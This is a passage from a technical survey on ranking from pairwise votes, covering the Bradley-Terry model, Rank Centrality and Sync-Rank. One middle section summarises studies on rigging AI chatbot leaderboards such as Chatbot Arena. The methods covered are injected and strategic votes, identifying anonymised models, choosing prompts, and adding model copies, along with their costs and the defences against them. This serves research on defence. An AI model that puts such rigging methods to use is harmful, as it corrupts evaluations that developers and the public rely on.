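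Fake accounts remove the limit on F/K, however honest the public is. If a site has 900 honest users and one person opens 900 accounts, half of its "voters" are dishonest. The share depends on how many accounts that person can open.

A limit on the share of votes avoids this problem, but a share measured across the whole site can mislead. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack that lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first on Chatbot Arena with 3,127 false votes. Those were less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million votes in the dataset. But they all involved one model, which had 47,703 votes of its own, so they made up about 6 per cent of the votes that determined its score.

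### How large a share reverses a result

Let e be the share of bad votes on a pair. With many votes, the stronger item's share of wins approaches:

- 1/2 + (1 – e)(p – 1/2) with random voters
- 1/2 + (1 – 2e)(p – 1/2) with mirrored voters
- (1 – e)p with opposite-weight voters

Random and mirrored voters shrink the stronger item's lead but do not reverse it as long as mirrored voters cast less than half the votes. Opposite-weight voters reverse the result once (1 – e)p falls below one half, which happens when e exceeds 1 – 1/(2p). The table shows the effect of 10 per cent bad votes and the share of votes that opposite-weight voters need to reverse the pair's order.

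| Honest share p | Random, e = 10% | Mirrored, e = 10% | Opposite-weight, e = 10% | Opposite-weight share that reverses the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.468 | 3.8% |
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.495 | 9.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 44.4% |

The difference between mirrored and opposite-weight voters comes from near-ties. When p is 0.52, a mirrored voter still picks the stronger item 48 per cent of the time, which is hardly worse than a coin toss, while an opposite-weight voter never picks it. Under BT, a share e of opposite-weight votes reverses every pair whose scores differ by a factor of less than 1/(1 – 2e). If a fifth of the votes are opposite-weight, that factor is 1.67.

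On a balanced schedule, random and mirrored voters also don't change the fitted order, because they pull every item's average win rate towards one half by the same factor. The fitted scores do move closer together. If mirrored voters cast a fifth of the votes on three items with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the fitted scores converge to a ratio of about 2.2 : 1.5 : 1. More votes can make up for the smaller gaps. If mirrored voters cast a share e of the votes, separating two nearly equal items takes about 1/(1 – 2e)² times as many votes, or 2.8 times as many for e = 20 per cent.

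Voters who choose at random can reverse the order of two items when the schedule is uneven. Suppose BT is true, with scores of 20 for A, 16 for B, 4 for D and 1 for C, and voters compare only adjacent items in the chain A – C – D – B. With honest votes, the fit recovers these scores and predicts that A beats B 56 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the votes are random, A's odds against C fall from 20 to 9.8. The odds of D over C and of B over D each fall only from 4 to 3.3, and they multiply to 11.2 for B over C. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although the stronger item still wins most votes in every pair that voters compared. Random votes reduce the log-odds most for lopsided results, and A's position depends on a single lopsided result.

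Opposite-weight voters are also not the most efficient attackers of a particular position. Return to scores of 4, 2 and 1 on a balanced schedule:

- At 25 per cent, opposite-weight voters reverse the majority between A and B.
- The fit keeps A first until they reach 32 per cent, because A's results against C also count.
- Byzantine voters who want B to overtake A need only 19 per cent, because they can favour B and oppose A in every pair.

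If the leader's average win rate exceeds the runner-up's by g, coordinated voters need to cast a share g/(1 + g) of the votes on every pair to erase the lead. They can therefore erase a lead of two percentage points with about 2 per cent of the votes.

### Why more votes do not rescue Rank Centrality

With honest votes, the error of Rank Centrality shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. Datar and colleagues prove that this stops being true when a constant share of voters follow the opposite-weight strategy. In their setting, each pair of n items enters the comparison graph with probability C log n / n, and k randomly chosen voters judge each compared pair. They show that for some true scores with skew b, and with high probability if C is large enough,

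relative L2 error ≥ [ C log n / (2√b + b + 2bC log n) ] · [ (b – 1) / (8√2 b(b + 1)) ] · F/K.

The number of votes per pair, k, does not appear in the bound. As n grows, the first factor approaches 1/(2b), so the whole expression approaches a positive constant.

The proof compares the actual random walk with the walk that honest votes would produce on average. Let Δ be the difference between their step probabilities. If walkers start in proportion to the true scores π̃, the honest walk leaves those proportions unchanged, and the entries of π̃ᵀΔ show how much each item gains or loses in one step of the actual walk. The researchers first show that

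relative L2 error ≥ ‖π̃ᵀΔ‖ / [ ‖π̃‖ (2√b + b‖Δ‖) ].

They then give half the items a high score and half a low one. Opposite-weight votes send extra walkers from the high group to the low group and hold back walkers going the other way. These errors all point in the same direction, so they add up, whereas random errors would largely cancel. The fraction's numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the number of neighbours, so that number cancels and leaves a constant.

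That constant is tiny. For b = 2 and F/K = 0.2, the limiting bound is 0.25 × 0.0147 × 0.2, or about 0.0007. The theorem proves that the error persists, but an error of 0.07 per cent would be too small to matter in practice.

The actual damage in the same construction is much larger, and with plentiful votes we can calculate it directly. As in the example that ended the first section, a fifth of voters who always pick the low item cut the high item's share of the votes from two thirds to 8/15. If votes between two high items or two low items split evenly, Rank Centrality scores high and low items 8 to 7 instead of 2 to 1, a relative L2 error of 0.25. Ignoring the votes and giving every item the same score would produce an error of 0.32.

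High items still score above low ones in this example. But the corrupted votes follow BT exactly, with scores in the ratio 8:7. Maximum likelihood therefore produces the same error, and no test of fit can detect it.

Datar and colleagues say in their proof sketch that if all true scores were equal, π̃ᵀΔ would be zero for every Δ. This is a mistake, although the theorem does not depend on it. For example, if two items are equally good and a fifth of voters always pick the same one while the rest split evenly, that item wins 60 per cent of the votes, and Rank Centrality scores the two items 3 to 2 instead of equally.

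### Random votes on a real leaderboard

Zhao and colleagues took the audits' dataset of 57,477 human votes on Chatbot Arena and treated its ranking as correct. They then gave some votes random labels. In a separate test, they simulated a developer who votes for one model whenever it appears.

| Model | Original rank | After 10% random votes | After a 10% attack in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
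| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

With random votes, one model rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Random voters favour no model, so these moves are not systematic gains or losses. If opponents are evenly matched, replacing a tenth of a model's votes with random ones typically changes its win total by only about 0.45 of the ordinary sampling error. Five-place moves after such a small change mainly reflect how closely packed the middle of the table was. The researchers report one rank per setting and no spread over repeated draws, so the figures only illustrate what can happen.

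The deliberate attack moved each of the three models up four to eleven places. It involved fewer false votes than one might expect from "10 per cent", because the attacker acts only when the favoured model appears, and the three models together appear in less than a tenth of the data. The three attacks combined therefore altered fewer than about 600 votes.

Careless votes are hard to find afterwards because careful voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with no time limit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the students never exceeded 0.28 for any pair of models on any criterion, and in several cases they scored below 0. A site that deleted votes for disagreeing with the majority would therefore delete many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues think comparing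 each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's is more promising, since people tend to agree more about systems than about single answers.

### Injected votes

A developer who wants to promote a model on Chatbot Arena faces two obstacles. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and it chooses which two models appear. Hiding the names is a weak obstacle, because Huang, Nasr and colleagues could tell with more than 95 per cent accuracy whether a given model had written a reply, for most of the 22 models they tested.

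The second obstacle matters more. With 129 models, a particular one appears in about 1.5 per cent of contests if the site picks them evenly. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore count both votes and interactions, meaning every prompt an attacker submits. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 interactions. Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes and 24,000 interactions, because that model had only 2,443 votes already. They write that moving one place takes under 1,000 votes, but two of the moves in their own results took more. Raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125.

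An attacker can get around the second obstacle because votes between two other models can also affect the favoured model's rank. Each such vote changes the scores of those two rivals and, through the fit, slightly changes every other score. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that use every contest with attacks that use only those involving the favoured model. They added simulated votes to a copy of the site's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. The table shows the average number of places gained by six models, which started at an average rank of 92. "New votes" in the table are what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions.

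| New votes | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack uses only the model's own contests | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Attack uses every contest | 5 | 10 | 22 |

The smallest number of new votes in these results is 5,000, or about 0.3 per cent of the dataset, although according to the abstract "hundreds of" new votes can improve a ranking. The six models also started, on average, in the lower half of the table. Among 22 further models, many of them near the top, the average gain was only about two places. GPT-4o mini never moved from fourth place, but one version of the attack raised GPT-4-1106-preview from twelfth to fifth.

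Min and colleagues then made the attack harder. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the contests, the average gain from 20,000 votes fell from ten places to between four and six. When the favoured model never appeared, the gain was still five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users during the attack reduced the average gain by about one place. These honest votes add little to the existing 1.7 million, and they support the old order only as strongly as the existing votes did.

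Oyarhoseini and colleagues used their influence formula to choose the votes and compared this method with Min and colleagues' attack on seven datasets. Their method took about 74 actions on average to move a model across a chosen line in the ranking, compared with 92 for the earlier attack. They stopped every run after 120 contests, so both averages could be too low if some runs had not yet succeeded.

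*Leaderboard Hacking* used a newer set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and allowed up to 10,000 strategic votes. The most effective strategy raised one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of the total. In further tests, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, as expected under the Bradley-Terry model, because the fit depends on shares of votes. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, gains of two or three places might therefore take up to about 100,000 votes. The smaller leaderboards, for code and search, are much easier to manipulate.

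Almost all of this evidence comes from copies of the data. The exception is a small test in October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues ran 100 automated queries on the live site and managed to submit votes despite its bot detection. They voted only for ties. A fifth of the replies came from a family of models released two days later, which suggests that the site was showing new models unusually often. False votes have the most effect in a model's first days, because it has few votes and appears often. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

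### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A manipulator can raise a model's rank using only honest votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write prompts only in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. *Leaderboard Hacking* simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of existing contests in each model's best language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some models moved after only 500 added contests. Grouping prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language would be harder to spot, and it produced gains of up to 14 places.

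None of the four voter models covers this case, because the votes are accurate for the prompts in question. The manipulation changes what the ranking measures. A method that screens out dishonest voters has no basis for rejecting these people.

Developers can also influence a ranking by changing which models are in it. As an earlier section showed, removing a weak item can swap the order of the two items above it, and adding items can do the same. When *Leaderboard Hacking* added ten copies of a well-chosen existing model, one target rose from 19th to fourth, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combining added models with chosen prompts lifted one model by 45 places.

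### Attacks on the data itself

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a stronger attacker, who can insert, delete or reverse comparisons before the ranking algorithm runs. The attacker wants one chosen item to rank first. The attacks target Rank Centrality and HodgeRank, which uses weighted least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the comparisons.

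Ma and colleagues describe the attack as a game between the attacker, who chooses the data, and the algorithm, which returns scores. A successful attack is a fixed point of this game, where the algorithm returns the attacker's target ranking from the altered data and the attacker has no reason to alter the data further. They prove that an attacker with complete information can make both algorithms produce the target ranking. They also report successful attacks with incomplete information, in simulations and on real data.

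For Rank Centrality, the attacker has to find step probabilities whose long-run shares are the desired scores. These exist for any positive scores, because the attacker can fill the comparison matrix with the BT probabilities for those scores, and detailed balance then makes the long-run shares proportional to them. Neither algorithm therefore has any built-in resistance to altered data. How much a real attacker could achieve depends on how many comparisons they can change.

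### What platforms can do

Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who worked with the Chatbot Arena team, measure a defence by how much it adds to the price of an attack. If an attack needs N actions and the site allows m per account, its cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (one-off cost of identifying the model).

With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is roughly the one-off cost, which they estimate at $440. Each defence raises one of the other terms:

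- Login through an email address, phone number or social media profile makes each account more expensive. Most honest users already have one of these, though some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.
- Rate limits lower m, so the attacker needs more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much ordinary users vote.
- CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, add a cost to every action.
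- Rejecting repeated prompts forces the attacker to prepare new ones, at an estimated $2.20 each.

At $2.20 per interaction, raising the lowest-ranked model four places would cost about $53,000, and raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. These estimates may be too high. They are based on the assumption that each new prompt requires a new tool for identifying the model, but Min and colleagues found that their tool still worked on prompts that were not in its training data.

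The other approach is to look for suspicious voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues use past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to produce a given voting record. They simulate many honest records and flag a user whose record is less likely than 99 per cent of them. By design, this also flags about one honest user in a hundred. The test catches attackers who vote at random when their favoured model is absent, but misses those who follow the public ranking in those contests. To catch them too, the researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate.

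Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards new votes against a strong favourite. When the filter dropped every win by a model with less than a 30 per cent predicted chance of winning, an attack that gained about ten places without the filter still gained six or seven. The filter also distorts honest data. If one model truly beats another 75 per cent of the time, the filter deletes all of the weaker model's wins, so the new votes that remain all favour the stronger model.

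Some defences change what a voter can do. Attackers gain most when they can skip comparisons that don't help them, so *Leaderboard Hacking* recommends limiting how many comparisons a user can view without voting. To counter attackers who choose their own prompts, it suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts would count no more than any other group.

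It also tested a scoring change that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. No defence in these studies stops an attacker who can pay enough real people to vote as instructed, a limit that Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge.

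## Sync-Rank: ranking by placing items on a half circle

Account limits and vote filters are meant to keep false votes out of a dataset. A ranking method can also limit the damage from those that get in. *Sync-Rank* (Cucuringu, 2015) does this by placing the items on a half circle, where a wildly wrong measurement has no more influence on an item's position than a correct one. Its advantage over older methods is large when comparisons record a margin, such as a goal difference, but mostly disappears when they record only who won.

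### Recovering angles from their differences

Sync-Rank treats ranking as a group synchronization problem, where the goal is to recover unknown rotations (or elements of another mathematical group) from noisy measurements of the differences between them. *Improved Computational Lower Bound of Estimation for Multi-Frequency Group Synchronization* (2026) gives cryo-electron microscopy as a standard example, in which researchers have images of many copies of a molecule and must work out how each copy was rotated.

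Angular synchronization estimates angles φ_1, …, φ_n from noisy measurements of the offsets φ_i – φ_j for some of the pairs. If every offset were exact and the comparison graph connected, we could fix one angle and find the rest by adding offsets along the graph's edges. With noisy data, the errors accumulate along each path. Singer (2009), in *Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming*, therefore proposed two methods that use all the offsets at once, and Sync-Rank applies both to ranking.

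Let r_i be the rank of item i among n items, with 1 for the best. The rank offset C_ij = r_i – r_j is negative when i ranks above j, and it lies between –(n – 1) and n – 1. Real data seldom contain rank offsets, so analysts substitute a similar quantity, such as a goal difference. For plain wins and losses, C_ij is –1 if i won and 1 if i lost.

### The algorithm

1. Turn each offset into an angle, Θ_ij = π C_ij / (n – 1), so that the largest possible offset becomes half a turn.
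2. Build a matrix H. Its entry for a compared pair is e^(ιΘ_ij), the point on the unit circle at angle Θ_ij, where ι is the imaginary unit. Its entry for any other pair is zero.
3. Divide each row of H by the item's number of neighbours, d_i, and compute the eigenvector v with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Read off the angle of each entry of v, which is a complex number.
5. Sort the items by angle.
6. Try all n cyclic shifts of this order, which move items from one end to the other, and keep the shift with the fewest upsets. An upset is a compared pair whose recorded result contradicts the ranking.

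Swapping i and j reverses the sign of Θ_ij. This makes H a Hermitian matrix, whose eigenvalues are real numbers, so "largest" has a meaning. The eigenvector satisfies

λ v_i = (1/d_i) Σ_j e^(ιΘ_ij) v_j,

where λ is the eigenvalue and the sum runs over the neighbours of i. Each term is a suggestion about where i belongs: start at neighbour j and turn by the measured offset. The item ends up in the direction of the sum of these suggestions.

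For example, if the true order of five items is A, B, C, D, E, each place in the order spans 180/4 = 45 degrees, so the items belong at 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. A's offset from C is 1 – 3 = –2 places, or –90 degrees, which puts A at 90 – 90 = 0 degrees. If all offsets are exact, every neighbour of an item gives the same angle for it, and λ equals 1.

The items have to fit on half a circle because a full circle would bring the best and worst items together. With five items spread over 360 degrees, an offset of four places would be a complete turn, so A and E would land on the same point.

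The shift is necessary because offsets determine the angles only up to a common rotation. For example, the eigenvector might place A, B, C, D and E at 300, 345, 30, 75 and 120 degrees. Sorting from zero gives C, D, E, A, B, which puts A and B behind three items they should beat and makes six upsets if every pair was compared. Moving A and B to the front removes all six. With noisy data, the wrong shift can produce the fewest upsets, which moves a whole block of items from one end of the ranking to the other.

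### The semidefinite version

Both of Singer's methods approximate the same problem, which is to choose angles that maximize

Σ e^(–ιφ_i) H_ij e^(ιφ_j).

This is hard to solve because each item's complex number must have length 1. The eigenvector method fixes only the sum of the squared lengths. The alternative is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices. It replaces the angles with a matrix whose (i, j) entry stands for e^(ι(φ_i – φ_j)), and requires that matrix to have ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. It drops only the condition that the matrix have rank one, meaning that a single set of angles could have produced it.

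Singer compared the two on 200 angles with about 3,000 measured offsets, some exact and the rest random. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true angles, where 1 is perfect.

| Share of exact offsets | Least squares | Eigenvector | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

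(This form of least squares works with complex numbers and fixes one angle in advance, so its collapse does not carry over directly to least-squares ranking.)

The semidefinite program is more accurate at moderate noise, but it has to handle a matrix with n² entries. Cucuringu puts the practical limit for standard solvers at about 10,000 items. Computing the eigenvector requires only repeated multiplication by H, and each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of compared pairs.

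The semidefinite version can also hold known ranks fixed. In simulations with 200 items and numerical offsets, fixing the ranks of only 10 or 25 items made the rest of the ranking much more accurate.

### Why large errors do little harm

Multiplying a neighbour's entry by e^(ιΘ_ij) rotates it without changing its length, so no measurement gets more weight than another. Suppose nine neighbours give the same position for an item and a tenth gives the opposite point on the circle. The sum of the ten unit vectors is eight units long and points to the position the nine gave. A plain average of the ten angles would be off by 180/10 = 18 degrees, or about ten places in a ranking of 100 items, where one place is 1.82 degrees.

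Least-squares ranking, an older alternative, places items on a line so that the differences between their positions best fit the offsets. This puts each item at the plain average of the positions implied by its neighbours' positions and the offsets.

The circle reduces the influence of bad measurements but does not remove it. If one neighbour in ten is off by 10 degrees, the direction of the sum moves by about one degree, just as the average does. The most harmful single error is about 96 degrees, which moves the direction of the sum by 6.4 degrees, or 3.5 places in a ranking of 100 items.

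Random errors also cancel one another. At the true angles, each exact offset adds 1 to the sum that Singer maximizes, while each random offset adds a step in a random direction. With 400 angles and 90 per cent random offsets, the 7,980 exact offsets add up to 7,980, while the 71,820 random ones add up to only about √71,820, or 268.

The method needs loops in the comparison graph to tell good offsets from bad. Exact offsets sum to zero around any triangle, like the log-odds in the triangle check, and Singer shows that repeated multiplication by H combines this evidence over longer and longer loops. The chain A – C – D – B from earlier sections has no loops, so Sync-Rank uses every measurement as it stands and, like the other methods, ranks B above A.

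### How much random error the method can take

Singer analysed the case in which every pair has an offset. Each is exact with probability 1 – η and otherwise falls anywhere on the circle with equal chance. The exact offsets then produce an eigenvalue of about n(1 – η), while the random ones alone produce eigenvalues up to about 2√n. Random matrix theory shows that the top eigenvector begins to line up with the true angles at half that level, when n(1 – η) exceeds √n, or

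1 – η > 1/√n.

For 100 items, the threshold is 10 per cent exact offsets. For 400, it is 5 per cent. Singer's simulations show what happens on either side of it:

| Share of exact offsets | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 100 angles | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Correlation, 400 angles | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | – | – |

Crossing the threshold guarantees only a better-than-chance correlation, and even with a high correlation the ranking can contain many errors. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a typical error of about 26 degrees per angle, or 14 places when 100 items are ranked on a half circle. At 0.99 the typical error is still four or five places. Adding items increases the typical error in places, because the angle errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n while the gaps between neighbouring ranks shrink faster, in proportion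 to 1/n.

When voters compare only some of the pairs, the threshold rises. Cucuringu quotes the condition 1 – η > √(n⁵/(8m³)) for m compared pairs, which Singer derived for a different kind of graph and called pessimistic. For 200 items and a fifth of all pairs, it requires about 80 per cent of the offsets to be exact. Singer's simulations suggest a threshold near √(n/(2m)), or one over the square root of the average number of neighbours, which is 16 per cent for the same data.

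### Tests with artificial errors

Cucuringu tested Sync-Rank on 200 items, with a fifth, half or all of the pairs compared, and averaged each result over 20 runs. The errors came from two models:

- Multiplicative uniform noise changes every offset by a random percentage, up to a limit η. With η = 50 per cent, a true offset of 10 becomes a number between 5 and 15.
- The Erdős-Rényi outliers model leaves each offset exact with probability 1 – η and otherwise replaces it with a random whole number between –(n – 1) and n – 1.

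Cucuringu expects multiplicative noise to be more realistic than the outliers model. The outliers model suits Sync-Rank particularly well because its random offsets, once turned into angles, spread evenly around the whole circle and nearly cancel.

The methods compared with Sync-Rank included least squares, an adapted form of Rank Centrality, and two other spectral methods, SerialRank and SVD ranking. SerialRank scores the similarity of two items by counting the opponents against whom they had the same result, then orders the items so that similar ones are close together. SVD ranking gets the order from the two leading singular vectors of the matrix of offsets, because that matrix has rank two when it is complete and the offsets are exact.

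When the comparisons were numerical offsets, both versions of Sync-Rank put far fewer pairs in the wrong order than any rival, under both kinds of noise. In a single example with 100 items, half the pairs compared and 75 per cent outliers, only Sync-Rank recovered a roughly accurate order. When the comparisons were wins and losses, it did about as well as the others.

Suppose voters compare all pairs of 200 items by numerical offset, and half the offsets are random. A first-order calculation then puts the typical error for an item in the middle of the ranking at about 4.5 places with Sync-Rank and about 12 with least squares.

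### Why wins and losses remove the advantage

A win-or-lose offset is always 1 or –1, so false results create no large outliers to suppress. Step 1 also makes all the angles tiny. With 200 items, a win counts for 180/199, or about 0.9 degrees, and even perfectly consistent results spread the whole ranking over less than two degrees.

On so short an arc, the circle behaves like a straight line. For small angles, e^(ιΘ) is approximately 1 + ιΘ, and putting this into the eigenvector equation gives, to first order,

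φ_i = (1/d_i) Σ_j (φ_j + Θ_ij).

This is again the least-squares rule, which places each item at the plain average of the positions its neighbours imply. If every pair has the same number of votes, the least-squares order is the order of total wins, which is also the BT order. So for more than a few dozen items, Sync-Rank applied to plain votes on a balanced schedule gives essentially the same ranking as counting wins.

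Cucuringu tried to restore some information about size with a "superiority score". For a pair i and j, the score is the number of items that lost to j but beat i, minus the number that lost to i but beat j. This score is used as the offset, so the offset is strongly negative when i is much better than j. This variant did rather poorly on artificial data.

An analyst with many votes per pair can instead use the estimated log-odds as offsets. Under BT, log-odds are differences of log-scores, so they have the additive form that synchronization assumes. They would need rescaling to fill the half circle, and a pair with few votes can produce a large estimate by chance.

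When several judges score the same pairs, Sync-Rank can add their H matrices and compute a single eigenvector, so each judge contributes one unit vector per pair. In Cucuringu's tests with five judges and 100 items, this was among the most accurate approaches for numerical offsets. SerialRank on the averaged results did better for wins and losses with random outliers, and its error was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the other methods' when all pairs were compared and at most a fifth of the results were random.

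### Soccer, Halo 2 and basketball

Real competitions have no known true ranking, so Cucuringu counted upsets. This count measures agreement with the recorded results rather than with the true ranking. Sync-Rank also minimizes this count in its last step.

For the 2013–14 English Premier League season, the offset between two teams was the number of times one beat the other minus the number of times it lost to them. Sync-Rank, least squares and SerialRank each produced 44 upsets, while the adapted Rank Centrality produced 46 and SVD ranking 66. The official table, which awards three points for a win and one for a draw, had 54. Sync-Rank and its semidefinite version gave the same ranking as least squares, with Chelsea first instead of the official champions, Manchester City.

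The small-angle calculation explains this. Two teams meet twice a season, so the largest possible offset is 2, which is only 19 degrees in a league of 20 teams.

The Halo 2 data come from a test version of the video game and contain 6,109 compared pairs among 535 players. Least squares, Sync-Rank and the adapted Rank Centrality had the fewest upsets. On 30 seasons of American college basketball, from 1985 to 2014, the same three methods had very similar results, while SVD ranking and SerialRank did clearly worse. The 2014 season had 351 teams, so a 20-point win became an angle of only 10 degrees. The real data therefore hardly tested the feature that makes Sync-Rank robust. An analyst who wants that protection must decide how large a plausible offset can be, then stretch the offsets to fill the half circle.

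The superiority-score variant did poorly on artificial data but was by far the best on basketball, where Cucuringu describes it as twice as good as any other method. He suggests that it did well because the schedule mostly pairs teams of similar strength. The two later comparisons described below did not include this variant. The result should be repeated before anyone relies on it, because a method trained specifically to reduce upsets later improved on ordinary rankings of the same seasons by only a few percentage points.

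### Later methods

The later paper *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (d'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi, 2019) improves SVD ranking by combining the two leading singular vectors instead of choosing between them. In a matrix of exact offsets, these vectors span a plane that contains the all-ones vector, and the direction in that plane perpendicular to the all-ones vector gives the positions. Unlike Sync-Rank, the method also returns scores. It has a guarantee under the outliers model if the scores are evenly spaced. On the order of n^(4/3) (log n)^(2/3) random comparisons then suffice to keep every item within a small multiple of n/log n places of its true rank. For 1,000 items, n/log n is about 145 places, so this guarantee too falls well short of an exact order.

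In their simulations with 1,000 and 3,000 items, Sync-Rank usually gave the better order. It led by a wide margin when the scores were skewed, with a few very strong items and many weak ones. With evenly spread scores, several methods, including least squares, matched it. On the basketball seasons, Sync-Rank had the fewest upsets of nine methods, but BT came close, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. The normalized SVD method came sixth.

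He, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *GNNRank*, trained a graph neural network, which learns a description of each item from its place in the graph of comparisons. The number of upsets changes only in jumps, so it cannot guide the training directly, and the researchers used smoother substitutes. The training does not require a true ranking. One version refines another method's ranking in a few steps, and it usually did best when it started from Sync-Rank's. On the basketball data, the best version had upsets in 18 per cent of compared pairs, against 23 per cent for BT. The researchers tried many variants and reported the one with the fewest upsets on each dataset, so the results somewhat overstate the network's performance.

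He and colleagues' figures for Sync-Rank itself are hard to believe. They report 43 per cent upsets on basketball, where random guessing would give about 50, and a Kendall's tau between 0.01 and 0.09 on artificial data with outliers. In one of those artificial tests, the data covered all pairs of 350 items and half the offsets were exact, well above Singer's threshold of about 5 per cent. For offsets scaled to the half circle, the theory predicts a correlation above 0.99. d'Aspremont and colleagues found Sync-Rank the best of nine methods on the same basketball seasons, and they cite a separate study that placed it among the two most accurate methods on average. Cucuringu is an author of both conflicting papers. The most likely explanation is a problem in how He and colleagues ran the older methods, since their Rank Centrality results were also close to random. If so, the gain they report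 from refining Sync-Rank's ranking, 24 percentage points fewer upsets on average, comes mostly from correcting that problem.

*Robust Angular Synchronization via Directed Graph Neural Networks* (He and Reinert, 2023) applied similar networks to angular synchronization itself. The method matched and often beat existing ones, including at high noise. It can also recover several sets of angles at once when nobody knows which set each measurement belongs to.

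A theorem about Sync-Rank's semidefinite version came only with *A theoretical guarantee for SyncRank* (Rao, 2025). The paper assumes that every pair has a measurement and adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each entry of the exact matrix. If σ is at most a constant times √(n/log n), then with high probability the semidefinite program has a unique solution, which has rank one and is therefore also the optimum of the hard problem that the program approximates.

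The abstract describes this as exact recovery of the ranking, but the theorem does not guarantee that the best-fitting angles are in the right order. At the largest noise the theorem covers, Rao's bound on the worst angle error is a constant, while neighbouring ranks are only π/(n – 1) apart. In simulations with a faster iterative method, at noise levels that Rao places safely below the threshold, the share of correctly ordered pairs stayed above 85 per cent, which is good accuracy but not exact recovery.

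### Random errors and deliberate ones

The guarantees and tests for Sync-Rank all concern random errors. Rao mentions "adversarial outliers" but describes them as completely randomized comparisons. Deliberate errors need not cancel out. If a fifth of the offsets on one item come from people who work together, those offsets can all point in the same sideways direction and turn the item by up to arcsin(0.2/0.8), or 14.5 degrees, which is eight places in a ranking of 100. Collecting more offsets does not help if the dishonest share stays the same. Least squares would do worse, since the same people could move an item from the middle of the ranking by about 20 places by reporting the largest possible offsets.

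When the data are wins and losses, Sync-Rank loses even this partial protection, and coordinated voters can manipulate it about as easily as a plain count of wins on a balanced schedule.

Some synchronization methods allow for an adversary. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, estimate how corrupted each measurement is by checking whether the loops through it are consistent. Their method gives less weight to measurements that are inconsistent with many loops, which improves the estimates for the others. They prove exact recovery even when an adversary chooses the corrupted measurements, as long as the share of corrupted loops through each measurement is below a constant.

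That limit is stricter than it seems. If a fifth of all measurements are corrupt and spread evenly, 36 per cent of the triangles through any given pair have a corrupt measurement on at least one of their other two sides. An adversary who concentrates on a few items can spoil a much larger share of the triangles around them.

The method also needs the honest measurements to be nearly exact, and plain votes are not. If all voters are honest and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the results are consistent, but the offsets around the triangle are –1, –1 and 1, which sum to –1 instead of zero. Log-odds based on many votes per pair come closer to being exact.

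Much of the newer theory still assumes random corruption. *Recovery Theory for Projected Power Iterations in Permutation Synchronization* (2026) studies a related problem in which the unknowns are permutations instead of angles. It proves that one step of an iterative method can recover every permutation with high probability, but it assumes that the corrupted measurements are uniformly random and that the starting estimate is independent of them. An attacker who knows the data and the algorithm can violate both assumptions.

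Sync-Rank also doesn't use voters' identities. Its only input is the offsets, so it can't distinguish one person who lies about fifty pairs from fifty people who each make one mistake. A record of who cast each vote would show the difference. Cucuringu lists detecting outlier voters, with a reputation for each voter as well as each item, among the problems for future work.

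## Byzantine Spectral Ranking: screening voters before scoring items

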